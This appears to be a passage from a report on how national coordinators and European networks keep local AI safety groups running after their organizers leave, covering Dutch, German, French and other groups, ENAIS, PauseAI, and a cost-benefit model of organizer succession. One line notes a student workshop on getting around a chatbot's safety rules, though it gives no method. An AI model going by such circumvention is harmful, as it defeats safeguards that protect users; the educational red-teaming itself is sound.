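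### What a coordinator could do

Suppose the only organizer of a group in a mid-sized city accepts a job abroad in May and moves in July. The organizer would happily pass on the passwords, mailing list and course plans, but nobody has offered to take over. In October a few members notice that no course has started.

A national coordinator could help at several points when a group's organizer moves away. If the group kept its contacts and materials in folders that the coordinator can also open, they would still be available after the move. The organizer could announce in May, on a monthly call with all the country's organizers, that the group needs a new leader. If the organizer forgot, the coordinator would still notice in September that nobody from the city had joined the call.

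The coordinator could then look for a successor beyond the group's regular members, for example among people in the city who took an online course but never came to a meeting. If nobody agreed, the coordinator could run the autumn course online so that newcomers still had something to join, then ask the keenest of them in the spring to take over the group. A coordinator with a legal entity could also hold the group's unspent money in the meantime, which an informal group cannot do in its own name.

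All this is mostly a stopgap, because a coordinator in another city cannot host a weekly reading group or put up posters. It is also a lot of work. If a coordinator looks after ten groups, each group changes its leader once a year, and each change takes 15 hours of calls and messages, the total is 150 hours a year, most of them between spring and autumn. A volunteer who gives ten hours a month, like the median organizer in the 2020 survey of EA groups, has only 120 hours a year for everything.

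### The Netherlands: from a forum to a foundation

In autumn 2023 the Dutch groups tried to share this kind of work among themselves. Groups from Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen and Utrecht each sent one or two people to a new coordination forum. The campaign group PauseAI, ENAIS and the Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about threats to humanity, also took part. Until then, contact between the groups had been mostly sporadic and informal, according to HenningB and Herbert. They already shared a WhatsApp community, which dated from a 2022 retreat and had 115 members.

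The forum's members decided to meet regularly for two quarters as an experiment, and voted for three provisional objectives:

- By the end of March 2024, they would develop a strategy for working with established academics.
- By the end of June, they would try out three activities for people who had finished an introductory course, such as a mentorship programme.
- Also by the end of June, they would hold a national event for at least 200 people.

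They meant to form a small working group for each objective. After the second meeting it was clear that nobody had the time, so they expected to do little more than share information and discuss problems. There is no record of how long the forum went on meeting or whether it reached any of its objectives.

The forum was a second unpaid job for people who were already short of time. Even if they had managed it, the forum might not have helped much with changes of leadership, because none of its three objectives concerned succession. The groups named ten bottlenecks, including a lack of jobs and too few supportive academics, but not the loss of organizers. Several groups were only about a year old and may not have lost a leader yet.

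By 2025, some of the same people wanted to pay a coordinator. In ENAIS's *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)*, seven people, including Herbert, invited expressions of interest in leading a new national organisation. The director would work 20 to 40 hours a week, run courses, give career advice, and support existing groups, nine of which were named in the advert. The full-time salary would be €45,000 to €78,000 a year before tax.

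Divided among nine groups, that salary comes to €5,000 to about €8,700 per group, similar to what many university groups used to request from Open Philanthropy for a year's activities. The director would also have had to work with research organisations and policymakers. ENAIS proposed to judge the organisation by how many people won fellowships, founded projects, changed careers or made new connections, so a director could do well on every measure while several local groups lapsed.

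The funding was not secured when the job was advertised, and the successful candidate might have had to apply for it themselves. There is no record that anyone took the job.

Also in 2025, the Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS) launched at a meet-up in Amsterdam, held with EA Netherlands and BlueDot Impact. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam* lists 37 registrations. No public record shows who runs or funds the network now, so it is impossible to say whether it has outlasted its founders or helped any local group.

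A third national organisation, Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), has grown out of the Groningen student group. Its *Over ons* ("About us") page describes a foundation with local chapters that share infrastructure. SAIN's director, Alexander Müller, calls Groningen the founding chapter and lists two more in Utrecht and Amsterdam. SAIN has taught its course to more than 100 students in at least nine rounds, and four experienced researchers supervise projects in its research hub. A student in Utrecht can therefore use a course and supervisors that the local organizers did not have to find.

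SAIN Utrecht was still active in September 2026, when it invited beginners to its *AI Safety Workshop* to spend an afternoon getting around a chatbot's safety rules. The organizers planned to end by introducing the chapter's three courses, on the fundamentals, governance and technical work.

Leadership of Groningen seems to have passed from its co-founder Postmus to Müller. But Müller is a master's student at Groningen, so the foundation may soon face the same problem as its chapters. Unlike an informal group, though, a Dutch foundation can hold a bank account and sign contracts whoever its director is.

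In late 2026 Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN) was looking for paid teams to found chapters in Eindhoven, Delft and The Hague. It calls these cities "new", but the AISafety.com directory still listed groups in Eindhoven and Delft as active in March. Either those groups have since lapsed, in which case the new chapters would revive them under another name, or SAIN plans to work alongside them or absorb them.

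Jelle Donders founded the AI safety groups in Eindhoven and Tilburg and now works towards a Dutch AI Security Institute, according to Foresight Institute's *Jelle Donders*. The Eindhoven group had already continued without him for a while, and both groups were active in March 2026. There is no record of a coordinator helping either group replace him.

### What two paid directors did for 16 groups

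EA Netherlands, which works on effective altruism as a whole, is the Dutch organisation with the most experience of changing leaders. It has two co-directors, who each work four days a week, and supports about 16 groups with about 40 organizers. It mentors organizers one-to-one, meets them every quarter and holds an annual retreat, which 20 people attended in 2025. In its review of that year, it reports that most university groups "successfully transitioned to new boards" and that it found possible new organizers in several cities.

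This is the most direct evidence from continental Europe that a coordinator can help with succession, but it isn't strong. The review comes from a grant renewal application, although EA Netherlands openly reports missed targets in it. It does not give the number of groups that changed boards or the number that failed to, and some groups would surely have found new leaders without help.

The retreat and other direct support for organizers cost about €5,000, or roughly €300 per group. The directors' time cost far more. Staff costs were €135,000 of EA Netherlands' spending of about €197,000, though the directors also ran courses, a coworking space and a conference. EA Netherlands depends on the Centre for Effective Altruism for most of its money.

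EA Netherlands also had a part in restarting an AI safety group in Amsterdam. A marketing professional attended one of its workshops, took its introductory course and became interested in AI safety. Within months she had "co-founded the revival" of the group. She now co-directs it, and has organised technical and governance courses and built a team of volunteers.

There is a record of at least one revival in continental Europe after all. The group is probably AI Safety Amsterdam, which has two co-directors, but there is no record of when or why it had stopped. If it stopped after November 2023, one of the six Dutch groups that seemed to have run without a break had in fact lapsed. That would raise the estimated lapse rate for the six from zero to about 7% a year, and the upper limit from 19% to about 28%.

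EA Netherlands runs a course that 87 people completed in 2025, and one of the course's graduates wanted to restart a group in Amsterdam. EA Netherlands does not describe any search for a new leader there. The graduate came from marketing, not research, so a group that recruits mainly future researchers would probably not have found her. She may also be less likely than future researchers to leave for a research fellowship.

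A coordinator can also speed up departures. EA Netherlands describes a computer science graduate who volunteered with a local AI safety group it had helped start. At a national AI safety retreat, the graduate heard a talk about working on European AI policy, then got a policy fellowship and later a research job. EA Netherlands counts this as a success, and it probably is one for the field, but the local group presumably lost a volunteer.

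### Germany: a new coordinator with one full-time employee

When Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) began in January 2026, it was no more secure than the "volatile student initiatives" it wanted to improve on. Its director, Jessica Pu Wang, paid the costs, and its technical lead, Manon Kempermann, agreed to start without pay. Kempermann had founded AI Safety Saarland and was also writing a thesis and mentoring Pathfinder fellows. A national organisation that recruits capable local organizers can weaken the groups it means to support, though AI Safety Saarland was still holding well-attended events in April 2026.

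SAIGE's first programme was a research incubator, which Kempermann adapted from the one in Saarbrücken. It ran online for three months, according to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang*. Mentors supervise research projects, and the programme follows the German semester dates, unlike many international courses. SAIGE wanted it to reach people in cities without a local group, so the programme could also give members something to do in a city whose organizer had just left.

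For spring 2026, SAIGE received 69 "mentorship applications" and accepted 22, or 32%. These seem to have come from people who wanted to be mentors, since SAIGE had put out a call for mentors and its advisers helped review the projects. If so, plenty of researchers were probably willing to help, but the figures don't measure student demand. There is no record of how many participants finished or whether any went on to lead a local group.

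SAIGE also helped people start local groups. In February 2026 its list of cities included Kassel, but by March Nuremberg had replaced it, and there is no record of what happened in Kassel. At least one of the new groups, in Frankfurt, was listed in the AISafety.com directory.

SAIGE had to wait for funding to carry out the plans that would help most when a local leader leaves. It wanted to bring local leaders together every six months, register as an association and provide shared software to reduce their administrative work. It had already spent a weekend with organizers from Aachen and Saarland to find out what they needed.

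Two local organizers commented on SAIGE's funding appeal. Jonathan Mannhart wrote that a reading group often cannot connect its members with the right people or change their careers. Nico Hillbrand, who organizes in Aachen, hoped for more coordination than Kairos and the EA network already provided, and for someone to approach senior professionals. Neither mentioned finding successors, perhaps because they had not needed any yet or had not thought of succession as something a national organisation could help with.

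SAIGE appealed for funding on Manifund, a website where people donate to projects. Donors get their money back if a project does not reach its minimum. SAIGE's director had the minimum lowered from $50,000 to $5,000. The budget included salaries for four other roles, partly to make SAIGE less dependent on its director.

By autumn 2026 SAIGE had hired Johannes Koch as a second full-time employee, after six months in which the director was the only one. There is no record of how much it has raised in total. The director has a 2026 fellowship from the Foresight Institute and plans a residential programme in Berlin. SAIGE has also moved into policy, for example by holding the event *An AI Safety and Prosperity Institute for Germany?* with the Hertie School AI Policy Initiative.

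SAIGE's founder still leads it, so it has not yet changed directors. A change should be easier now that a second employee knows the work. SAIGE has helped new groups start, but there is no record of it keeping an existing German group from closing.

### France, Hungary, Bulgaria and Poland

France's CeSIA, now a professional centre, grew out of a student association that organised nationally from the start while focusing on its founders' four universities, according to *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*.

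Starting nationally makes it easier to find a leader. In the earlier invented example, a group with five eligible members, each with a 20% chance of agreeing to lead, had a 67% chance of finding someone. An association that can choose from five such people at each of four universities has a chance of:

1 − 0.8^20 = 99%

This assumes that members decide independently and that a leader can live in any of the four cities. A national association can be led from any of them, but someone in Lyon cannot run a weekly meeting in Rennes. The association could therefore survive while one of its campus groups becomes inactive.

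CeSIA shows that students can create a permanent organization, but there is little evidence about its effect on local groups. The Sorbonne student group disappeared from the AISafety.com directory in early 2026, although it presumably had access to CeSIA's free teaching materials. There is no record of CeSIA helping a French group replace its organizer.

AI Safety Hungary is the clearest example of a national organisation that outlasted its founder's leadership. Its founder, Gergő, went on to become director of ENAIS and later of EA UK, according to the list of advisers in SAIGE's funding appeal. The organisation was still very active in March 2026. It had several paid staff, so several people besides the founder knew how to run it.

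National coordination has been less successful at keeping other groups active, as the dormant student group in Budapest shows. A paid national team can keep running its own courses when a student group stops, and people at that university can still apply for them. But they lose the weekly contact with other students that a local group provides.

AI Safety Bulgaria went in the opposite direction, from national courses to meetings in Sofia. The courses did not depend on an organizer in each city, so losing one person in a smaller city could not end them there, but the whole country depended on the same few volunteers. There is no record of how the organization has handled a change of leaders, or of any local group it has kept going.

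AI Safety Poland has tried appointing a director for a fixed term. Its staff were unpaid, and Jakub Nowak agreed to be half-time director for six months, until the end of September 2026 (AI Safety Poland, 2026). Nowak could then continue full-time if the job suited them and there was funding. It is unclear whether they did. With a fixed term, the other volunteers at least know when they may need a new director, which many local groups learn only when their organizer announces a move.

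The directory allows a rough comparison between national and local groups. In March 2026, all seven national groups it listed in continental Europe had one of its two highest labels, compared with 20 of the 26 city and university groups (77%). If labels were unrelated to group type, there would still be a 21% chance that all seven national groups would be among the 27 with high labels, so the difference could easily be due to chance. National groups may also look more active because they keep better websites.

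### PauseAI's paid and volunteer chapters

PauseAI campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Unlike groups that teach courses, its chapters mainly protest, lobby and speak to journalists, but they also lose volunteers. The central organisation, PauseAI Global, gives national groups publicity materials, coaching, small grants and a system for signing up new volunteers, and the national groups coach the local groups in their country. Volunteers run most national groups, but in 2025 PauseAI advertised for paid leaders in Britain and France.

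PauseAI's German chapter has a full-time volunteer whose main task is to support local groups. The volunteer plans the first event with people in a new city and travels there to help. The local group then joins a monthly call and can get topics and activities for its meetings from the national chapter. The chapter also promises to keep the group stable if its leader has to leave, but there is no record of how often this has worked. The need is real, since some of PauseAI's early groups ended when one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away.

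PauseAI Global has also continued under a new leader. Joep Meindertsma, who started the organisation in 2023, now sits on its board. His successor, chief executive Maxime Fournes, had spent two unpaid years mostly building up its volunteer chapter in France.

Paying chapter leaders has made running out of money a more serious risk. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, all of which PauseAI Global used to pay. Under a new model, national chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own money. PauseAI Global could pay the UK staff only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had no funding after that. PauseAI UK reported in an appeal on Manifund that it had about three months' money left, even if it spent as little as possible.

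PauseAI Global was short of money too, with enough to last until October 2026. It needed about $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and continue operating. It is unclear whether PauseAI Global or the British chapter has closed its funding gap. The French chapter seemed safer because it had more than 100 paying members and its own payroll.

A volunteer chapter could keep meeting if PauseAI Global closed, but it might lose its accounts. In 2026 PauseAI was taking ownership of its chapters' web addresses and social media channels so that it could withdraw them from a chapter that abandoned its principles. This also prevents a departing leader from taking the passwords. But if PauseAI Global ran out of money, every chapter could lose access at the same time. A local group that gives its accounts to a coordinator would be wise to keep its own copy of the mailing list and course materials.

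## Can a European network keep local groups going, and can it keep its own staff?

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) lost its director in late 2025 and does not seem to have announced a successor, but its course programme, AI Safety Collab, has kept running. The programme is probably the most useful thing ENAIS offers a group that has just changed leaders, because a new organizer can run a course without designing one. ENAIS has also tried to start groups in cities and countries that had none, but this work depended much more on the director than the courses did. In Brussels, the best-documented case, the plan for a paid founder seems to have failed.

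### What AI Safety Collab does for a new organizer

An organizer who joins AI Safety Collab can manage without the previous organizer's course files. In summer 2025 ENAIS offered a technical track, based on CeSIA's free textbook, and a governance track with BlueDot Impact's curriculum. Local organizers copied an application form, made publicity from templates and advertised the course in their city. ENAIS trained the facilitators and tried to find some for groups that had none. Amplify, a marketing agency, offered to run an online campaign for free if the group paid for the advertisements. After the course, organizers had to hold one-to-one conversations with the keenest participants, which are also a good time to look for a successor.

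For the winter 2026 round, AI Safety Collab estimated that organizers would spend 2 to 10 hours a week on outreach and up to 3 hours a week once the course began. An organizer who signed up on the last possible day, 28 December, would have spent about 5 to 39 hours in total. The median EA organizer in the 2020 survey would have had about 20 hours over the same period.

The dates are less convenient for groups that change leaders in the autumn. Sign-up for the summer 2025 round closed on 6 July, and the next round did not begin until 26 January 2026, when the German winter semester was nearly over. A student who took over a group in September could have used BlueDot Impact's curriculum in the meantime, but would have had to handle applications and scheduling without the central team.

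### What the German report measured

AIS Collab Germany published figures for two early rounds of the programme. The percentages in the table follow from its counts.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Completed the course | 30 | 38 |
| Completed, as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |
| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
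| Moderators | 16 | 9 |
| In-person discussion groups | 2–4 | 1 |
| Survey responses | About 18 | About 8 |

In 2025 ENAIS advertised a completion rate of 63% for earlier rounds, the same as the German figure for summer 2024. If ENAIS took its number from the German figure, it leaves out everyone who applied but never attended. AI Safety Collab's later figure of 54% may leave them out too.

AIS Collab Germany also asked participants whether they would have engaged with AI safety without the course. About half said no in the first round (roughly nine people) and about a quarter in the second (roughly two). Around a quarter in each round were interested in a career in the field. People who enjoyed a course are more likely to fill in a survey about it, so these shares are probably too high for all participants.

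The organizers and moderators together seem to have spent nine or ten hours for each person who completed the course. At that rate, a local group that wanted eight people to finish would need 72 to 80 hours of work, more than seven months of the median EA organizer's time. Sharing the work through a central team could therefore substantially help a group with one or two volunteers.

The report has no data on participants after the course, though it recommends surveying them three months later. It therefore does not show whether any of them went on to run a group, or whether the groups that took part lasted longer than others.

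### Can a shared course keep a group alive?

By spring 2025 the programme had grown to 372 applicants, of whom 236 joined a discussion group. They came from more than 30 countries, according to AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*. The programme's 2026 page for the Better Futures Fellowship lists 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over 11 rounds. ENAIS has elsewhere claimed "thousands of participants", which fits the number of applicants better than the number of participants.

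Participants were spread thinly across Europe. In the spring 2025 intake, London had 32, Paris 15 and Berlin 12, but Budapest and Amsterdam had only five each and Oslo four. Since a discussion group needs at least five people, Amsterdam could have formed an in-person group only if all five had chosen the same track and been free at the same time.

Online groups solve this problem, and they can also serve people who would rather not study in English. Osmani, who lives in Spain, and a facilitator in Mexico offered a Spanish-language group in the winter 2026 round. But online groups, like the national online courses, cannot replace local meetings.

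AI Safety Collab also needs local groups. Most of its spring 2025 applicants came through established groups, so it would probably have had fewer applicants if many of those groups had become inactive.

Its effect on the supply of new leaders is likely to be modest. Suppose that a group recruits eight people and 54% of them finish, which is about four. If each has a 20% chance of agreeing to lead, as in the earlier invented example, the chance that at least one agrees is:

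1 − 0.8^4 = 59%

This is optimistic, because few people are ready to lead a group after a four-week introduction and some of them will soon move away.

AI Safety Collab reports that its rounds have led to several new local groups, but does not name them. AI Safety Hungary and Safe AI London were among the existing groups that took part. AI Safety Hungary, which has paid staff, has stayed active, but Safe AI London has lapsed. It was a project of Arcadia Impact, a larger British organisation that may simply have chosen to end it.

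### What became of the plan for Brussels

In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* (2024), Gergő called for people to found a group in the city. Brussels had several think tanks working on AI safety, but no paid organizer to bring people together and, as far as Gergő knew, no university group. A founder could have run courses for professionals, held events and helped students start their own groups. Gergő also asked for criticism of the plan and warned that a badly run group could do more harm in Brussels than elsewhere because so much European AI policy is made there.

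Two local people had already joined the project, and neither was likely to leave at the end of a degree. Tom Dugnoille, a software engineer who organized for EA Brussels, had lived in the city for nine years. Armand Bosquillon de Jenlis, an independent researcher, had lived in Belgium for 31 years.

ENAIS then invited expressions of interest from possible founding directors. It hoped to pay €80,000 to €120,000 a year before tax but, as with the Dutch post, had not secured the money. ENAIS does not seem to have announced a hire.

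Dugnoille went ahead anyway. In August 2025, BlueDot Impact and a group called AI Safety Brussels held an informal evening in a café. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up Brussels* called it "our first community gathering in Brussels", and about 25 people signed up. Dugnoille and AI Safety Brussels later hosted a larger event with short talks, BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, which had about 60 people on the guest list.

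By June 2026 a new name, Brussels AGI Collective, had appeared. Its event *Future-Proofing Europe*, a talk about a report on European AI policy, had 34 people signed up. It took place in the same community centre as the larger meetup, and BlueDot Impact supported both, so the Collective may be AI Safety Brussels under a new name. But the invitation mentions neither the earlier group nor ENAIS, so AI Safety Brussels may instead have stopped.

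People interested in AI safety can therefore still meet in Brussels, but it is hard to judge how much ENAIS contributed. Its call may have encouraged Dugnoille or put him in touch with helpers, but the later support came from BlueDot Impact, and the evenings cost far less than a director's salary.

### Dublin, the Netherlands and other places

In October 2025, ENAIS named AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety as groups it had helped to start, but it did not name Brussels or say how it had helped. Dennis Howell, ENAIS's head of operations, was also one of the Dutch network's founders. This gave the network an experienced organizer, but it left two organisations relying on the same person.

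ENAIS also invited people from any other city or country to ask for help. In its call for founders, Gergő offered to talk with anyone starting or already running a city or national group. More hands-on support would go mainly to people willing to work on a group for at least 20 hours a week, now or later. Gergő especially wanted experienced professionals to apply, because they could attract others like them. He referred university groups to Kairos.

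This preference makes sense if the aim is to build lasting organisations, but it leaves out most of the volunteers whose groups are at risk. Someone who has just inherited a city group and can spare ten hours a month could get advice, but probably not much practical help. The calls for founders also don't cover what should happen when the founder leaves.

### From temporary volunteers to a single director

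ENAIS began in March 2023 with people from several countries who found European work on AI safety too scattered. In its announcement, ENAIS said it expected one or more permanent staff to take over from its volunteer board and set the long-term strategy. It invited people to express interest but told them not to quit their jobs yet, because it had no funding for the posts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which recommends grants for wealthy donors to make, listed $55,000 for ENAIS in the second half of 2023. By November, ENAIS had funding for part-time salaries, according to HenningB and Herbert.

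At the time of the Brussels call in 2024, ENAIS had co-directors, Gergő Gáspár and Manuel Allgaier. This could have made a later handover easier, but when ENAIS advertised for a Dutch director in 2025, Gáspár signed the advertisement as the only director of ENAIS. Neither he nor Allgaier seems to have explained the change publicly.

Gergő's career shows how an organizer can leave one group after another and still stay in the field. According to EA UK, he began in 2019 with a student group at a university in Budapest, which grew into a city group and then a national one. After founding AI Safety Hungary, he spent about two years as a part-time director of ENAIS, then moved to London to lead EA UK. Each time he moved, a larger organisation gained an experienced organizer and the one he left had to replace him.

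### The terms of the vacant post

In October 2025 ENAIS advertised for a new director to work 20 to 25 hours a week for six months, starting in late November or early December, at €25 to €40 an hour. Over 26 weeks, that comes to between €13,000 and €26,000. Full-time for a year, the same rates would come to between €52,000 and about €83,000. Most of that range is below what ENAIS had hoped to pay the founder of a single city group.

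Renewal depended on the director's performance and ENAIS's finances, and the director's duties included raising money for new projects. A contract that began in December would have ended in about June, leaving little time to learn the job, start a programme and find a funder for it. These terms may suit someone who wants to try the work alongside another job, but they are less suitable for an organisation that wants to avoid another search within a year.

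ENAIS had not announced a new director on its EA Forum page by April 2026, so it is unclear whether anyone took the post. ENAIS may have found nobody suitable, run out of money for the salary, or hired a director without announcing it publicly. It was short of money that winter, since it could not pay facilitators.

### Which services outlasted the director?

The table shows who did the main work before Gergő left and what ENAIS has publicly done since. An activity may have continued without a public post.

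| Service | Who ran it in 2025 | Activity since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Collab | Dennis Howell, Lili Csabai and a volunteer | A course in January 2026 and a fellowship from August |
| Help for new groups | Gergő | No new call by April 2026 |
| Newsletter for organizers | Gergő | No edition on the EA Forum page by April 2026 |
| Policy course | Kambar Orazbekov and a colleague | No new round announced by April 2026 |

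AI Safety Collab was the easiest service to continue because it already had its own staff. According to the German report, they had also automated some of the administration and improved the written guidance. The programme would have kept running without a new director's involvement.

The help for new groups depended much more on Gergő, who wrote the calls and took the advisory conversations himself. ENAIS left the next director to decide whether to expand this work. The newsletter is harder to judge, because the EA Forum page showed no edition after early 2025, well before Gergő left, and he also published on his own Substack. ENAIS's *There are now monthly coordination calls for European AIS field builders* announced a 25-minute call for organizers each month. Any staff member with time could have taken over these calls, but it is not clear whether anyone did.

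Amplify's marketing help is also personally linked to Gergő, who co-founded the agency. The invitation to the winter 2026 round offered outreach templates but did not mention Amplify. He may have withdrawn the offer when he left, or the team may have thought such a short course didn't need a campaign.

The remaining staff have also taken the programme in a new direction. In June 2026, *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course* (Lili, Kambar and Dennis, 2026) announced the Better Futures Fellowship, which is about how to make the long-term future good, assuming humanity survives. AIS Collab (2026) moved the fellowship's start from 10 to 31 August. Lili, Kambar and Dennis had all worked for ENAIS before Gergő left, so the network kept at least some of its experienced staff.

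ENAIS (2026) said in *Applications Open* in July that the fellowship is not an introductory course and that applicants should already know the subject. Local organizers could still register their interest, but a group with a new leader usually needs a beginners' course at the start of the academic year. It is unclear whether AI Safety Collab also offered one that autumn. A programme can therefore become less useful to the groups that relied on it even if it keeps its staff.

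### What the board preserved

Esben Kran, who wrote the founding announcement in 2023, was still on the board in October 2025. Dušan D. Nešić and Jonathan Claybrough had served since at least the Brussels call. Teun van der Weij had moved from the staff to the board, and Gergő had joined the board when he stepped down as director. Gergő was the only one of the nine people thanked in the founding announcement who was still on the board or staff.

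These members could tell a new director why ENAIS had tried something and whom to ask for money. They could also hire a replacement, whereas an informal group often has no one with the authority to do so when its only organizer leaves. Gergő was to help choose and train his successor, so the handover could continue after he stepped down as director.

A board that meets once a month cannot do a director's daily work. Its members had other jobs, and Gergő had a national organisation to run. The board could preserve contacts and knowledge, and the operations staff could keep the courses going, but someone still had to write to a would-be founder in a city without a group and follow up a few weeks later. *In-person AI safety communities*, an April 2026 copy of the AISafety.com directory, lists ENAIS as active, but that does not show whether anyone was still doing this outreach.

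## Is it always a loss when a group ends?

When an organizer leaves for a job in AI safety and the group ends, the field may still gain. That depends mainly on how many people the group would have brought into the field, how soon they could have started work, and how likely someone is to restart the group. Nobody has measured these things for a European group. A city that loses its only group stands to gain much less than the field does from the organizer's new job.

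### The argument for letting a group go

*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, from early 2025, predicts that once AI systems can do nearly all the work people now do remotely, they will also do AI safety research, making human researchers largely obsolete. On this view, training new researchers is worthwhile only if they can start before then, so "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". The guide therefore advises groups to concentrate on people who could contribute within two or three years, and organizers who do valuable research to protect their time for it.

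Antonio makes a similar concession without relying on a forecast. Many people who would lead an EA group well prefer to join an AI safety group or work directly on a problem. He thinks this may not matter in the end, because their work could outweigh what the group would have achieved. A commenter on the short-timelines guide who had started an AI safety club at college regretted much of the time it took, since direct work had turned out to have far more impact.

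The best-documented example of an organizer who moved into the field comes from an American group, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative. Yixiong, an organizer there, had dinner with a student, Parv, and brought Parv into the team within about a week. Parv then did a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. The group placed at least 15 members in 2025–26, which it calls an outlier year. It also reports that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship had shown an early interest in AI safety, so some of them might have entered the field even without the group.

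If organizers' careers really are a group's largest result, that is also a reason to keep the group open so it can produce more organizers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, includes the story of Gabriel Wu, who joined a weekly discussion at Harvard as a first-year student. Older students kept prompting Wu to apply for programmes. After they graduated, Wu became director of Harvard's group and later went to work on alignment at OpenAI. The grantmaker picked such stories to illustrate success, but a group's next leader could miss similar opportunities if the current one lets the group lapse.

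### Is there time for new students to become useful?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all predicted that an AI system good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

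The philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would double the rate of scientific progress, and about a one-in-five chance that it would arrive within five years. Wiblin reported the same median from an August interview. Ord was describing a different milestone, and both statements came before METR's estimate.

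Students may also need less time than the short-timelines argument assumes. Kairos (2026) used to think that the most promising people in its programmes (roughly the top 30% for Pathfinder) took one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates about five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency and are more willing to drop out of university or leave a well-paid job. Kairos has not published the data behind this estimate, and it announced the change while hiring for its own expansion.

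Even at this speed, the academic calendar matters. A student who joins a group in February 2027 could be doing useful work between July and November. One who joins in October 2027 would start between March and July 2028, which could be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also judges outreach to college students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045. Faster careers also make succession harder, because a member who leaves after nine months has had little time to lead.

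### Reasons to keep a group alive

The short-timelines guide still recommends finding a successor. Its simplest reason is that able students arrive every year. Application numbers are good evidence of demand. Georgia Tech's group received 244 applications for its introductory courses in autumn 2025 and 115 the following spring. SPAR, a research programme run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

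It is harder to show that these students need a local group. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 82 of 329 respondents (25%) named a university group among the four most important influences on their careers. The grantmaker warns that some respondents came from organisations that recruit people into the field, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. Students now have more programmes to choose from, so a group may make less difference than it did then.

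The guide also argues that AI may take longer than expected. It quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who gave a 38% chance that AI would replace nearly all remote workers in 2025 or 2026. An organizer who closed a group in early 2025 because of that forecast would have turned away two years of new students, many of whom could have been working in the field by now.

An organizer can quickly change their mind about an AI forecast, but may not be able to restart a group that closed because of it. Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that most forecasters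 had expected progress to be slower than it was. In the three months before AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift longer than the time many students spend leading a group.

The guide offers no data for its claim that finding a successor is much easier than reviving a group. The claim probably matches the experience of the two students at the University of Pennsylvania, who were still trying to recover the old group's accounts. In Amsterdam, however, a newcomer helped restart a group within months of taking a course.

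Two other reasons do not depend on students becoming researchers in time. A group could help with advocacy, and some have already helped persuade professors to sign a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But Open Philanthropy did not allow the groups it funded to do political work or lobbying, so many could not have gone much further. A group can also support members who are frightened by what they are learning. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, thought he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do without Harvard's group. This kind of support may matter more if advanced AI arrives soon.

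### Take the job now or train a successor first?

Suppose an organizer can start a research job in January 2027, or ask to start six months later and spend the spring term training a successor. We can compare the two choices in years of research work, using invented but plausible numbers:

- The group takes 20 people a year through its course.
- Because of the group, 2% of them enter the field, and each does three years of work that would not otherwise have happened.
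- The group has a 70% chance of surviving if the organizer stays for the term, and 30% otherwise. If it survives, it lasts two more years.
- If it lapses, there is a 25% chance that someone revives it quickly enough for nothing to be lost.
- A year of the organizer's research is worth as much as a year of a recruit's.

The expected gain from staying is:

(0.7 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.25) × 2 × 20 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.72 years

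An organizer who stays loses half a year of their own research, so it is slightly better for the field if the group ends. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain from staying (years) | Cost of staying (years) | Better for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.50 | Stay |
| Only 10 people a year take the course | 0.36 | 0.50 | Leave |
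| 5% enter the field because of the group | 1.80 | 0.50 | Stay |
| Recruits would have entered anyway, six months later | 0.12 | 0.50 | Leave |
| The chance of revival is 60% | 0.38 | 0.50 | Leave |
| The group already has a 60% chance of surviving without the extra term | 0.18 | 0.50 | Leave |
| The employer won't wait, and finding another job takes six months longer | 0.72 | 1.00 | Leave |
| The organizer can do research half-time during the term | 0.72 | 0.25 | Stay |

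The share of people who enter the field because of the group is probably the hardest number to estimate. Georgia Tech's group accepted about 169 people onto its courses in 2025–26, so 15 placements would be about 9%. But that was an unusually good year, some of those placed may have joined earlier, and others would have found a way in without the group. Sometimes a group only helps people enter the field sooner. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, guessed that having people in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety saved perhaps six months.

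The grantmaker's main argument for this kind of work is that a person can almost double their lifetime impact by persuading one equally talented friend to enter the field. In the example, though, the extra term produces only 0.24 additional recruits on average, so the organizer would be giving up half a year of research for about a one-in-four chance of recruiting such a friend.

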